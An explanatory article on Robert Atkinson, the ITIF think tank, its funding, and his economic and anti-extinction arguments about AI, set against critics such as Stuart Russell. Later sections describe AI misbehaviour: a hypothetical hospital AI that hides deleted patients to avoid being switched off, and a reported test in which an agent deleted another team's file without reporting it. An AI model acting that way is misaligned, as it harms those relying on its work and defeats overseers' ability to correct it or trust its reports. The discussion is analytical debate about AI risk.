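# Robert Atkinson, ITIF and the case against fears of AI extinction

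## Who is Robert Atkinson, and what did he build at ITIF?

Robert D. Atkinson is an American policy analyst who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank for technology policy, in 2006 and ran it for twenty years. He has consistently argued that governments should speed up new technology and seldom slow it down. Since 2015 he has made this argument about artificial intelligence, particularly in response to fears that AI could one day destroy humanity.

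An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Some AI researchers, and some heads of the companies that build the most capable systems, think a superintelligence outside human control would pose an existential risk, and many of them want governments to act before anyone builds one. Atkinson considers the fear unfounded and rejects existential risk as a guide to AI policy. His background is in economic development, not computer science, and ITIF, the institution he built, takes money from many of the companies whose products are at issue.

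### Career before ITIF

Atkinson earned a master's degree in urban and regional planning from the University of Oregon and a doctorate in city and regional planning from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to *Robert D. Atkinson*, ITIF's biography of its founder. He then worked as a project director at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology until Congress defunded it in 1995. There he led *The Technological Reshaping of Metropolitan America*, a report on how the information technology revolution was changing American cities.

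He then became the first executive director of the Rhode Island Economic Policy Council, a public-private body on which the governor and legislative leaders sat with business and union leaders. He drafted an economic development strategy for the state and worked with the legislature and the executive branch to carry out its ten-point agenda. After that, he spent eight years as a vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to the centrist Democrats of the Clinton years. He directed its Technology & New Economy Project and wrote on broadband, online commerce, privacy, offshoring and tax credits for research.

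### The founding

Nextgov's *New technology policy think tank established* announced ITIF in March 2006. Two former members of Congress, Republican Jennifer Dunn of Washington State and Democrat Calvin Dooley of California, became its co-chairs. ITIF has continued to pair a Republican with a Democrat, later naming Democrat Ron Kind of Wisconsin to serve beside Republican Philip English of Pennsylvania.

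Dooley promised "an independent voice" in technology policy, but Nextgov also reported that the founders had set ITIF up in partnership with the IT Industry Council, a technology trade association. The board reflects this tie. ITIF's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for its first year lists Rhett Dawson, then the council's president, as treasurer. Jason Oxman, a later president of the council, was treasurer in the year to February 2024.

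ITIF was small at first. The same return lists $609,000 in contributions, a board of five and four people on the payroll, with a salary of $160,000 for Atkinson. Siviq's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, a compilation of the think tank's later tax filings, puts revenue at $8.3 million in the year to February 2022, the highest in the series. Revenue then fell three years in a row, to $6.6 million in the year to February 2024 and $5.8 million the year after, when ITIF spent $1.1 million more than it took in. It had 43 employees in the year to February 2024, and pay and benefits made up about 70 percent of its spending.

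### How ITIF seeks influence

ITIF describes innovation as "almost always a force for good" and holds that public policy should nearly always err on the side of promoting it. It also says that it rejects fixed doctrine and looks for evidence against its own views. Unlike libertarian think tanks that want government to stand aside, ITIF wants it to fund research and support key industries. Atkinson has explained the economics behind this approach in several books.

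Like other Washington think tanks, ITIF has its staff write reports and opinion articles, hold public events, brief officials and testify before legislatures. Atkinson alone has testified to Congress more than 30 times. In the autumn of 2025, ITIF also ran Tech Policy 101, a seminar series on emerging technologies and the policy questions they raise, open only to congressional and federal staff. Committee and agency aides draft much of the text that becomes law, so a course for them is a way to influence policy early and with little publicity.

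According to Siviq, ITIF reported no lobbying on its tax return for the year to February 2024. American tax law defines lobbying narrowly. A charity may publish an analysis that takes a side on a bill, or testify at a committee's written invitation, without either counting as lobbying. ITIF can therefore try to influence legislation with work that counts as education.

Specialized centers do much of ITIF's work, on subjects from clean energy and drug development to antitrust and industrial strategy. The important one for AI is the Center for Data Innovation, which Daniel Castro directed for years before he succeeded Atkinson as president of ITIF. According to its *About the Center*, it has staff in Washington, London and Brussels and works on open data, AI and internet-connected devices. The Brussels staff matter because the European Union has written some of the most far-reaching technology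 laws, including its AI Act.

ITIF claims considerable influence on policy. It lists among its results a program of regional innovation hubs in the CHIPS and Science Act, the post of federal chief information officer under President Obama, and an executive order on AI from President Trump that it links to the Center's advocacy. Mostly, it says only that a law "reflected" or "mirrored" a proposal. Many groups were asking for similar things, so a resemblance between a report and a statute cannot show whose request led to the law. ITIF also states that the High Court in New Delhi relied heavily on its research when the court created a new way to block websites that pirate on a large scale. That claim is firmer because readers can check it against the court's written reasons. ITIF also points to the University of Pennsylvania's think-tank index, which ranked it first in the world for science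 and technology policy, though the index measured reputation rather than effect on law.

Access is easier to document. The ITIF biography lists appointments under five presidents:

| Administration | Atkinson's appointments |
|---|---|
| Clinton | Commission on Workers, Communities, and Economic Change in the New Economy |
| George W. Bush | Chair of the National Surface Transportation Infrastructure Financing Commission |
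| Obama | National Innovation and Competitiveness Strategy Advisory Board; National Advisory Council on Innovation and Entrepreneurship; co-chair of the China-U.S. Innovation Policy Experts Group |
| Trump, first term | Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence |
| Biden | State Department advisory committee on international communications; Export-Import Bank's Council on China Competition |

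The first Trump administration appointed Atkinson to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which the United States and 14 other countries founded in 2020 to work out how AI could best benefit society. The White House science office invited only a handful of American experts, according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute, one of whose professors also joined. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, promoted the partnership in the press, and ITIF's website quotes his praise of the think tank's "in-depth, objective analysis." The appointment shows that the White House valued Atkinson's advice on AI policy, but it is little evidence of his technical judgment, since his earlier posts had concerned transport finance, entrepreneurship and China.

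### Who pays for it

Contributions made up about 96 percent of ITIF's revenue in the year to February 2024. ITIF's *Our Supporters* names everyone who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, apart from one anonymous donor, but does not list the amounts. Of the roughly sixty entries, five are foundations and nearly all the rest are companies or trade associations. The list includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It also includes Walmart, Disney, two railroad interests, drug makers such as Pfizer and Merck, and telecom companies such as AT&T and Verizon.

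In February 2017, Gizmodo Australia went through trade groups' tax forms and found four large donors to ITIF between 2011 and 2014. The wireless industry's association gave $235,000, the cable industry's gave $220,000, the Information Technology Industry Council gave about $199,000 and the Motion Picture Association of America gave $174,000. ITIF spent roughly $13 million over about the same period, according to filings compiled by Siviq, so the combined $828,000 or so covered about 6 percent of its costs. That total leaves out direct gifts from companies, which ITIF did not have to disclose, but it is consistent with an ITIF spokesperson's statement to the outlet that no single supporter provided more than a single-digit share of the budget.

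Foundations also fund ITIF. The Hewlett Foundation's November 2020 grant record, *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, lists $100,000 over two years for general operations, partly to help ITIF hire a fellow in cybersecurity and technology policy.

### Does the money matter?

Critics have complained about both disclosure and content. The disclosure complaint came from Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels. Its *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020), written with the German group LobbyControl, pointed out that Google's entry in the EU's lobby register listed membership of the Center for Data Innovation, while the Center's own entry did not mention Google. Corporate Europe Observatory filed a complaint against the Center and ITIF for failing to disclose their ties to technology companies and trade groups, which it alleged had helped to set up, fund and oversee the Center.

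Critics complain that ITIF's positions suit its funders. Gizmodo Australia gave the example of city-owned broadband networks, which the cable industry opposed. ITIF, which received cable money, criticized the "broadband populists" who wanted them. Its defense of the largest technology companies fits the same pattern: ITIF (2025) called attacks on them "voguish" and blamed a superficial understanding of what the companies do. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power, places ITIF and its Center in a network of company-funded bodies that fought Europe's digital laws.

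ITIF told SOMO that this was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and an ad hominem attack that evaded the substance of its analysis. It said it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money, and that it had sometimes criticized those companies or backed reforms they disliked. Its spokesperson had earlier compared ITIF to a newspaper in comments to Gizmodo, with a firewall between the people who bring in revenue and the people who write.

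This is a fairly convincing defense of Atkinson's sincerity. He was running a technology project at the Progressive Policy Institute in the late 1990s, and his book on long waves of innovation came out in 2005, before ITIF had any donors. His present work on China is also awkward for companies that build or sell a great deal there. But SOMO concedes that each think tank may believe every word it publishes. It argues that companies will still pick out the ones whose beliefs help them and pay for more analysts and events. Legislators then hear that view more often, and hear less from people no company wants to fund.

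If that is right, the funding is a good reason not to mistake the volume of ITIF's output for a consensus, and to look harder at figures that depend on an analyst's assumptions, such as the Center's estimate that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe's economy 31 billion euros over five years. But the funding cannot settle whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Atkinson's case on that question rests on claims about how AI works and how technology develops, which anyone can test without knowing who funded his work.

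Technology companies have an obvious stake in antitrust law, and ITIF's defense of large firms fits that interest, but its donors disagree about existential risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a donor, has repeatedly warned of catastrophe from AI. SpaceX, another donor, belongs largely to Elon Musk, and ITIF once mocked his alarm about AI with a satirical prize. Their gifts may have had nothing to do with AI safety, but they make it hard to argue that the industry dictated Atkinson's position on extinction.

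### The 2026 succession

In September 2025 ITIF announced that Atkinson would retire as president at the end of April 2026 and that Castro, the board's unanimous choice, would take over in May. Castro had joined ITIF in 2007, a year after it was founded, and had been a vice president and head of the Center for Data Innovation. He specializes in data and AI policy, and Atkinson credited him with already steering much of ITIF's strategy. ITIF confirmed that Castro's first day as president was 4 May 2026 and said it would continue to work on AI policy, among other subjects, under him.

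Atkinson gave up the presidency and stayed on as a senior fellow. He now writes mostly about industrial competition with China. Of the twelve recent publications ITIF lists for him from late September to late November 2026, nine deal with China in their titles or summaries, and another criticizes Washington for talking about AI at the expense of every other advanced industry. On 17 November he opened ITIF's *National Economic Power Conference* (2026), which publicly presented an 18-month research project that the Smith Richardson Foundation helped fund. The program calls China's drive to dominate advanced industries an "existential threat" to American technological leadership, power and security.

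He is still active in the AI dispute, though. On 3 October 2026 he spoke in a Washington debate against the motion that the risks of artificial intelligence outweigh its benefits. Five days later he published an essay arguing that human brains are wired to panic about technological doom.

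## What economic theory lies behind his view of AI?

Atkinson had a theory of economic growth long before he wrote about AI. Under this theory, which he calls innovation economics, new technology and rising productivity (output per hour of work) drive growth, and government should actively promote both. Most of his positions on AI apply this theory.

### Innovation economics

He set out the theory in *Supply-Side Follies* (2006), an attack on the economic policy of George W. Bush. Supply-siders think growth comes from accumulating capital, so they want government to cut taxes on saving and investment and otherwise leave markets alone. Atkinson denied that tax cuts had made the economy more productive. He also rejected the Democrats' main alternative, a return to Keynesian economics, which relies on spending to keep the economy growing.

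*Economic Doctrines and Policy Differences*, which Atkinson co-wrote, points out that many liberals share the conservatives' premise. ITIF calls these liberals' school "Rubinomics," after Robert Rubin, the Clinton Treasury secretary who favored balanced budgets. Both camps want more capital but disagree about how to get it. Atkinson thinks both are wrong about what raises living standards, which he attributes mostly to innovation. A trucking company that buys ten more trucks of the same kind has more capital, but one that learns to carry the same freight with half the trucks has innovated.

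Atkinson's economic theory leads him to favor an active state. In *Innovation Economics*, Atkinson and Ezell (2012) argued that a weak innovation economy had contributed to the Great Recession and delayed the recovery, and offered a plan for the United States to regain its lead by 2020. ITIF's version of innovation economics calls for public investment in research and other foundations of innovation, often in partnership with companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) called ITIF the "foremost proponent" of innovation strategy and counted Atkinson among the thinkers trying to explain government's role in the economy to a country that prefers to deny it.

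Atkinson wants both light regulation and research subsidies because he expects them to get new technology into use sooner. Libertarian critics of AI regulation usually oppose such subsidies. His think tank also criticizes free-market orthodoxy. ITIF's *“Khanservative” Antitrust Is Not the Answer to the Failure of Neoliberalism* (2025) blames that orthodoxy for "way too much financial deregulation," for ignoring the loss of American industry and for dismissing income inequality.

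If AI behaves like earlier technologies, the theory gives a good reason to want it quickly. But the theory doesn't account for a harm that would end growth, so Atkinson needs separate arguments about extinction.

### "Big Is Beautiful"

In *Big Is Beautiful* (2018), Atkinson and Michael Lind, a co-founder of the think tank New America, argue that large firms beat small ones on nearly every economic measure, including innovation. They make an exception for technology start-ups, but say that a start-up succeeds by getting big.

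They reported that workers at large firms earned 54 percent more in 2015 than workers at companies with fewer than 100 employees. ITIF puts the average productivity advantage of the four largest firms in an industry at 37 percent. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together spent more on research in 2021 than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms.

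Small firms' reputation for creating jobs goes back to David Birch, an MIT researcher who reported in 1979 that businesses with fewer than 100 workers had created more than 80 percent of new jobs. In *Debunking the Myth of Small Business Job Creation*, Atkinson and Lind cite a replication for a slightly later period that put small firms' share at 56 percent, close to their share of existing jobs. They also cite a 2010 study in which small firms' advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for firms' age, since young firms grow fast and most of them are small.

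Atkinson and Lind therefore want policy to be "size neutral," with no tax breaks or regulatory exemptions for being small and no penalty for being large. They accept that many of the problems critics blame on monopoly are real, but in *Is Big Business Really That Bad?* (2018) they call aggressive antitrust enforcement "malpractice." ITIF's 2024 article cites the cases of RCA and AT&T. The Justice Department made RCA, then the world's largest consumer electronics firm, give away its patents, and Japanese companies benefited. After the breakup of AT&T, Bell Labs declined and foreign firms took over the market for telecom equipment. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thought by contrast that past antitrust cases had opened the way for new companies. A handful of cases cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody knows what RCA or AT&T would have done if left alone.

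Stacy Mitchell, who campaigns for independent businesses and whom the book places in a "cult of small business," reviewed it harshly in *The Truth About Big Business* (Washington Monthly, 2018). She found that the 54 percent figure compared individual workplaces rather than firms, so a Gap store with 30 employees counted as small. With the right data, she wrote, large firms still pay more on average, but the gap is much narrower and disappears for the lower-paid half of workers. She seems right that the gap is narrower, and ITIF's 2025 article puts it at 38 percent. Her claim about the lower-paid half is harder to reconcile with that article's finding that firms with fewer than ten workers employed a fifth of the workforce in 2007 but 42 percent of low-wage workers. However, that finding does not show that the same worker would earn more at a large firm.

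Ryan Decker (2019), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, was more sympathetic, but his criticism was more damaging. He agreed that large firms are more productive on average and that small ones do not deserve their reputation for creating jobs. But he argued that a few young firms each year go on to create many jobs and account for much of the growth in productivity. No one can identify these firms in advance, so a policy that burdens small firms will also burden the next Google. Established firms can also overlook their own inventions, and Decker noted that the book itself describes how Apple made a business out of Xerox's ideas.

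He also doubted that the policy was neutral. The authors want subsidies for big corporations that face state-backed foreign rivals. Ending exemptions for small firms would also favor large ones, since a compliance department costs about the same whether it serves 50 workers or 50,000.

The book's argument could easily be used to defend the largest AI developers. Atkinson did not use it that way in his main statements on AI and work, in 2018 and 2023, but his ITIF colleague Joseph Coniglio did in ITIF's *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee* (2025). Coniglio said competition among AI models was flourishing, partly because of partnerships between model developers and large digital companies.

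### Why he expects the jobs to come back

An obvious difficulty for innovation economics is that if productivity means making the same things with fewer people, faster innovation might leave many people without work. Atkinson (2016) put this fear first among the five myths in *“It's Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In HuffPost's *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, he replied to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, MIT professors who had written that workers were "losing the race against the machine."

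Atkinson (2018) made the argument most fully in testimony to California's Little Hoover Commission, which oversees the state government. He argued that companies automate to cut costs, and that competition makes them pass most of the saving to customers as lower prices, while some goes to workers as higher wages. In later versions, some also goes to profits. People spend the money, and the businesses they buy from hire more staff, mostly in occupations that already exist. Economists call the opposing belief, that the amount of work is fixed, the lump of labor fallacy.

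Suppose a firm employs 100 workers at $50,000 each, then installs software that lets 80 of them do the same work. Its wage bill falls from $5 million to $4 million. If we ignore the price of the software and the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers, they have $1 million more a year to spend on other things, such as restaurant meals and home repairs. If all of that money becomes wages of $50,000, it pays for 20 jobs, the same number the firm cut.

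Several conditions must hold for that to happen. If $300,000 of the customers' $1 million goes on imports and rent, the remaining $700,000 pays for only 14 jobs. The 20 people who lost their jobs must be able to do the new ones. They also used to spend $1 million a year, so while they are out of work, restaurants and builders gain the customers' million but lose up to a million from the unemployed, and may have no reason to hire. Savings, unemployment benefits or lower interest rates have to keep total spending up until the 20 are back at work.

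In a statement to a Senate forum on AI, Atkinson (2023) wrote that outside recessions, the Federal Reserve "ensures full employment." That fairly describes much of recent American history, but his conclusion then depends on competent policy as well as on markets.

Now suppose AI can also do three-quarters of the new work. The customers' $1 million then supports five jobs, and $750,000 goes to the owners of the software, chips and power plants. The owners will spend that money too, but largely on things AI also helps make. If AI can do all the new work, no jobs come back at $50,000. People could still find work by charging less than the machines cost. Pay would then fall, but the number of jobs might not.

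Atkinson told the California commission that higher consumption would create jobs unless "magic" AI could do all of that work as well. Yet he called the fear of running out of work "absurd on its face," because people will always want nicer vacations and larger homes. Those wants won't protect jobs if machines can satisfy them, so his confidence depends on a forecast about what AI can do. In 2018 he said it was hard to imagine technology replacing firefighters, massage therapists, executives and trial lawyers, among others. In late 2026, executives and trial lawyers look much less safe from replacement than firefighters.

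He has a stronger reply to the best-known forecast, by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. If all of those jobs vanished over 20 years and no new demand appeared, the workforce would shrink at a compound rate of 3.1 percent a year. Atkinson said that productivity grew faster than that in the 1960s and that unemployment was low.

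The comparison assumes that the jobs disappear over 20 years. If the same jobs disappeared in five, the loss would be about 12 percent a year, far outside American experience. Atkinson said the mechanism works the same way whether productivity grows at 1 percent a year or 10 percent. Spending might work the same way at both rates, but people cannot retrain ten times as fast.

### What 165 years of occupations show

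ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), which Atkinson wrote with the research assistant John Wu, tests the fear against history. Atkinson and Wu used census data on American occupations from 1850 to 2015, which University of Minnesota researchers had matched to a constant set of job categories. They used the data to calculate churn, a measure of how much the mix of occupations changed in each decade.

If total employment grows by 10 percent, an occupation with 1,000 bakers would need 1,100 to keep pace. If there are only 1,040, the shortfall of 60 counts as churn, and so would an excess of 60. Atkinson and Wu added up these gaps for all occupations and divided by the number of jobs at the start of the decade. A second measure that left out slow-growing occupations showed much the same trend.

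| Period | Churn, 1950 job categories | Churn, 2010 job categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1870, per decade | over 50% | no data |
| 1960s | over 25% | 46% |
| 2000s | 14% | 18% |
| 2010–2015 (five years) | 6% | 10% |

Atkinson and Wu concluded that churn was at its lowest level since at least 1850. However, the last row covers only half a decade. At the same pace, churn over a full decade would be roughly 12 percent using the older categories and 20 percent using the newer ones. Both figures are low by historical standards, so the main finding holds, but churn was no longer falling under the newer categories.

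It was harder to work out how much of the change was due to technology. Atkinson and Wu decided this occupation by occupation, which they admit was "clearly a judgement call and subject to errors." They attributed the first 7,000 car-repair jobs in the 1910s to technology, but later growth to rising incomes and the move to the suburbs. They said household appliances caused the decline in domestic servants. For factory jobs lost in the 2000s, they assumed that trade had caused half.

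By this count, technology directly destroyed more jobs than it created in every decade. It created 83 jobs for every 100 it destroyed in the 1950s, the best decade, and 33 in the 2000s. Atkinson's theory predicts this, because a company would save nothing by automating if building the machines took as much labor as they replaced. Total employment still grew, which he attributes to spending. In the 1960s, over half of net new jobs were for cleaners, freight handlers, maids and secretaries, occupations that new technology had not created.

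The record is good evidence that Americans have so far found other work after automation, but weaker evidence about what happened to the individuals who lost their jobs. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2019) compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations over almost the same period, 1850 to 2010. When new technology closely resembled the work of an occupation, workers already in it tended to have lower wages and employment afterward. Industries with more innovation became more productive, but a smaller share of their income went to labor. Both findings are compatible with growth in the total number of jobs, though the second suggests that workers cannot count on receiving the savings as pay.

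Atkinson wants the government to help displaced workers. *False Alarmism* calls for better income support and for letting people train while they collect unemployment benefits, partly so that the public will keep accepting new technology. He rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would pay people to stay idle.

*False Alarmism* also uses the theory that technology arrives in long waves to predict when the next wave would come. Five years before ChatGPT appeared, Atkinson and Wu wrote that the wave was coming, "but likely not for a while," and that robots and AI were still rudimentary.

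### The forecast against the figures for 2026

In his 2023 Senate statement, Atkinson still expected gradual change and job losses that would be "modest at worst," even with the arrival of language models. Frey and Osborne had rated insurance underwriters' jobs most at risk, and as evidence against them he noted that the number of underwriters grew by 16.4 percent between 2013 and the end of 2021. ITIF's 2018 analysis had found the lowest-paid occupations most exposed to automation, but he now thought language models might have more effect on routine office work.

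Atkinson wrote that nearly all studies find "no net negative effect" on employment from gains in productivity, though he did not claim that AI would have no effect on it. In his 2018 testimony, he went further and invoked Say's law, the principle that supply creates its own demand. He argued that outside recessions, the number of jobs follows the number of people who want to work, so the only valid way to forecast jobs is to forecast the labor force. In 2025, ITIF still described the labor market as calm, with the odds of losing a job to a downsizing or closure at their lowest since records began in the 1990s.

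If Atkinson is right, unemployment should stay low however many tasks AI takes over, and so far it has. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put the rate at 4.0 percent. The loss of 6,000 jobs in November was tiny relative to the size of the U.S. economy.

Companies have openly blamed AI for fairly few layoffs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its trend. Those jobs add to total employment, but they come from building AI, not from customers spending what AI has saved them, and many will end when the construction does.

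The layoff count can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace staff with AI without saying so. According to Fortune, Goldman sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, which fits Atkinson's concession about office work. The count also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire. Hiring had stalled by November, according to HRD America. AI may not be the cause, but a company that needs fewer people can often shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, long before it lays anyone off.

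## Why does he think AI will not wipe out humanity, and do his reasons hold?

Atkinson built his case against extinction fears between a panel discussion in June 2015 and a report in June 2016. His chief opponent was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. They were closer on policy than that year's name-calling suggests, but they disagreed about what would make a machine dangerous.

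### The panel and the Luddite Award

ITIF held the panel in Washington on 30 June 2015, after Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had voiced fears about advanced AI. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists five speakers: Russell, Atkinson, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech. Castro opened the event, and Russell later wrote that Atkinson had chaired it.

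ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) reports that the speakers' guesses about when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years. Veloso did not expect anyone to combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine. Arkin called AI researchers "an arrogant crew" and thought safety was too important to leave to them.

Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be under way. He also warned that doomsday scenarios could dry up research funding or provoke a backlash. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he accused some of the panelists of Luddism. Medill (2015), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, paraphrased him as saying that if a risk is too high, society should turn down the benefit, however important. If that paraphrase is accurate, he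 shared this principle with those who fear AI and disputed only the size of the risk.

On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its Luddite Award, a mock prize for holding back innovation. First on the list were "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking, followed by campaigners for a ban on "killer robots". Other nominees included states that restricted license plate readers and the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels. In *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, Price (2015) quoted ITIF's argument that it was debatable whether machines would ever become fully autonomous, but that it "should not be debatable" that this was "more like a century than a decade" away.

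Russell replied three days later with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), they pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the computer age, had also worried about superhuman machines. If such people were Luddites, they wrote, the word had lost its meaning. They said they wanted AI research to continue, and that keeping AI beneficial would ensure this. They argued that the hardest questions about control might take decades to answer, so researchers should start even if superhuman machines were decades off.

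They also had a good answer to Atkinson's fear that alarm would deprive AI research of money. Investment had reached a record during the two years in which the debate intensified, and Musk himself had helped fund OpenAI's billion-dollar launch. Alarm may still have put off some funders, but it had not caused a shortage.

In January 2016 ITIF gave the award to the alarmists, who had won 27 percent of an online vote. The vote is weak evidence of public opinion, because there were ten candidates and the voters chose to take part. Atkinson now said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested more than Musk in AI research, including research on safety. He objected to their language, especially Musk's remark about "summoning the demon."

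### The five myths

Atkinson set out his full argument that June, in *“It's Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths* (2016). The five myths were that AI will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, destroy privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate humanity. He replied that AI will make some skills unnecessary, as the car did with horse riding, but will create new ones. On privacy, he argued that existing data laws cover AI and that Congress can pass more. He also held that most AI systems are less biased than human decision-makers.

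Atkinson's case against the fear of extermination was a response to Nick Bostrom in particular, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made that fear respectable. In a version published by HuffPost, Atkinson quoted Bostrom's image of a world of economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit." He gave four reasons for dismissing this scenario. Russell and Tegmark had written their reply six months earlier, before most of these reasons were in print, so the answers to them come largely from other sources.

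### Slowing chips

Atkinson argued that people overestimated the pace of progress, because silicon chips were improving more slowly and AI had advanced only modestly outside deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Physics supports his point about chips. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus noted that transistors were approaching the size of atoms. Engineers cannot keep shrinking them forever, so a field that relied on smaller transistors would eventually slow down.

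But developers can also buy more chips, design chips specifically for AI, and find methods that need less computing. The exception for deep learning was also very large, since deep learning produced today's leading models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

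These figures are rough because there are few very long tasks to test on. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for one model, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought that guess much too conservative.

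Models have also become strong at mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model behind both products took 30 hours to formalize the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

Atkinson can fairly point out that coding and mathematics suit AI unusually well, because computers can check the answers and use them to train the model. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that cannot judge which plans are worth pursuing would be unlikely to take over the world.

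However, AI may now be speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes a study METR conducted inside Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own work probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is about right, though, slower chips are a weak reason to expect slow progress.

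Atkinson has not changed his mind. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, Atkinson (2026) saw no reason to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) "anytime soon, if ever." He could still be right, but ITIF's 2015 position that nobody should even debate a date within decades is much harder to defend.

### Different kinds of minds

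Atkinson also argued that machines and human minds are "completely different systems," so even major advances in computing are unlikely to produce humanity's intellect, imagination or adaptability. This argument has some merit, because evolution gave people bodies, social instincts and a drive to survive, and nothing guarantees that a program trained on text will acquire any of them. Many people who picture a machine takeover do seem to imagine machines with human ambitions.

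Russell's argument applies even if the machine isn't humanlike. On the 2015 panel he described the problem as a system that takes in more information than you do, looks further ahead and has slightly different goals. He made the point again in a New York Times essay excerpted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), writing that people give machines objectives and that a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve its objective, even a badly chosen one.

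Suppose a hospital tells a machine to shorten its waiting list. The machine could schedule operations better, or it could delete patients from the list. If the staff would switch it off for deleting patients, a machine that plans far enough ahead has a reason to hide the deletions, because it can't shorten the list once it is off. It doesn't have to hate anyone or be conscious. ITIF had brought up self-awareness with its talk of "Skynet," and Russell and Tegmark called self-awareness a red herring for this reason.

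Atkinson also misses this when he compares AI to shovels and tractors. Unlike a tractor, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) chooses how to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

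That falls far short of extinction. Russell explained why a very capable planner with the wrong goal would be dangerous, but his argument alone cannot show that anyone will build one, or that people would fail to correct its smaller mistakes first. It does show that a machine could be dangerous even if it were quite unlike a person, so Atkinson's point about minds is irrelevant.

### Performance, competence and sandwiches

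Atkinson took his third reason from Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner. When a person does something well, we rightly assume that they can do related things. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, warned against assuming the same of machines. A chess program could beat any human but could not explain its moves in general terms or teach the game. An image program could label a photograph "baby with a stuffed toy" but could not tell a robot where to reach to change the baby's diaper. Brooks wrote that inferring from such feats that machines might conquer humanity was like seeing a better car engine and expecting warp drives.

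This was a good description of AI in 2015, and Atkinson repeated the warp-drive line to the Senate forum in 2023. But Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to failures too, arguing that a machine's strange failures need not reveal a deep lack of ability, just as its successes need not reveal deep understanding. Brooks himself noted that many researchers had wrongly dismissed backpropagation, the method behind deep learning.

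A single model can also do a far wider range of work than before. Anthropic reports that the model that formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Atkinson's 2016 statement that virtually all AI is narrow no longer describes the leading systems. Their abilities remain uneven, as METR's results on judgment show, so Brooks's warning is still useful to anyone who reads benchmark scores.

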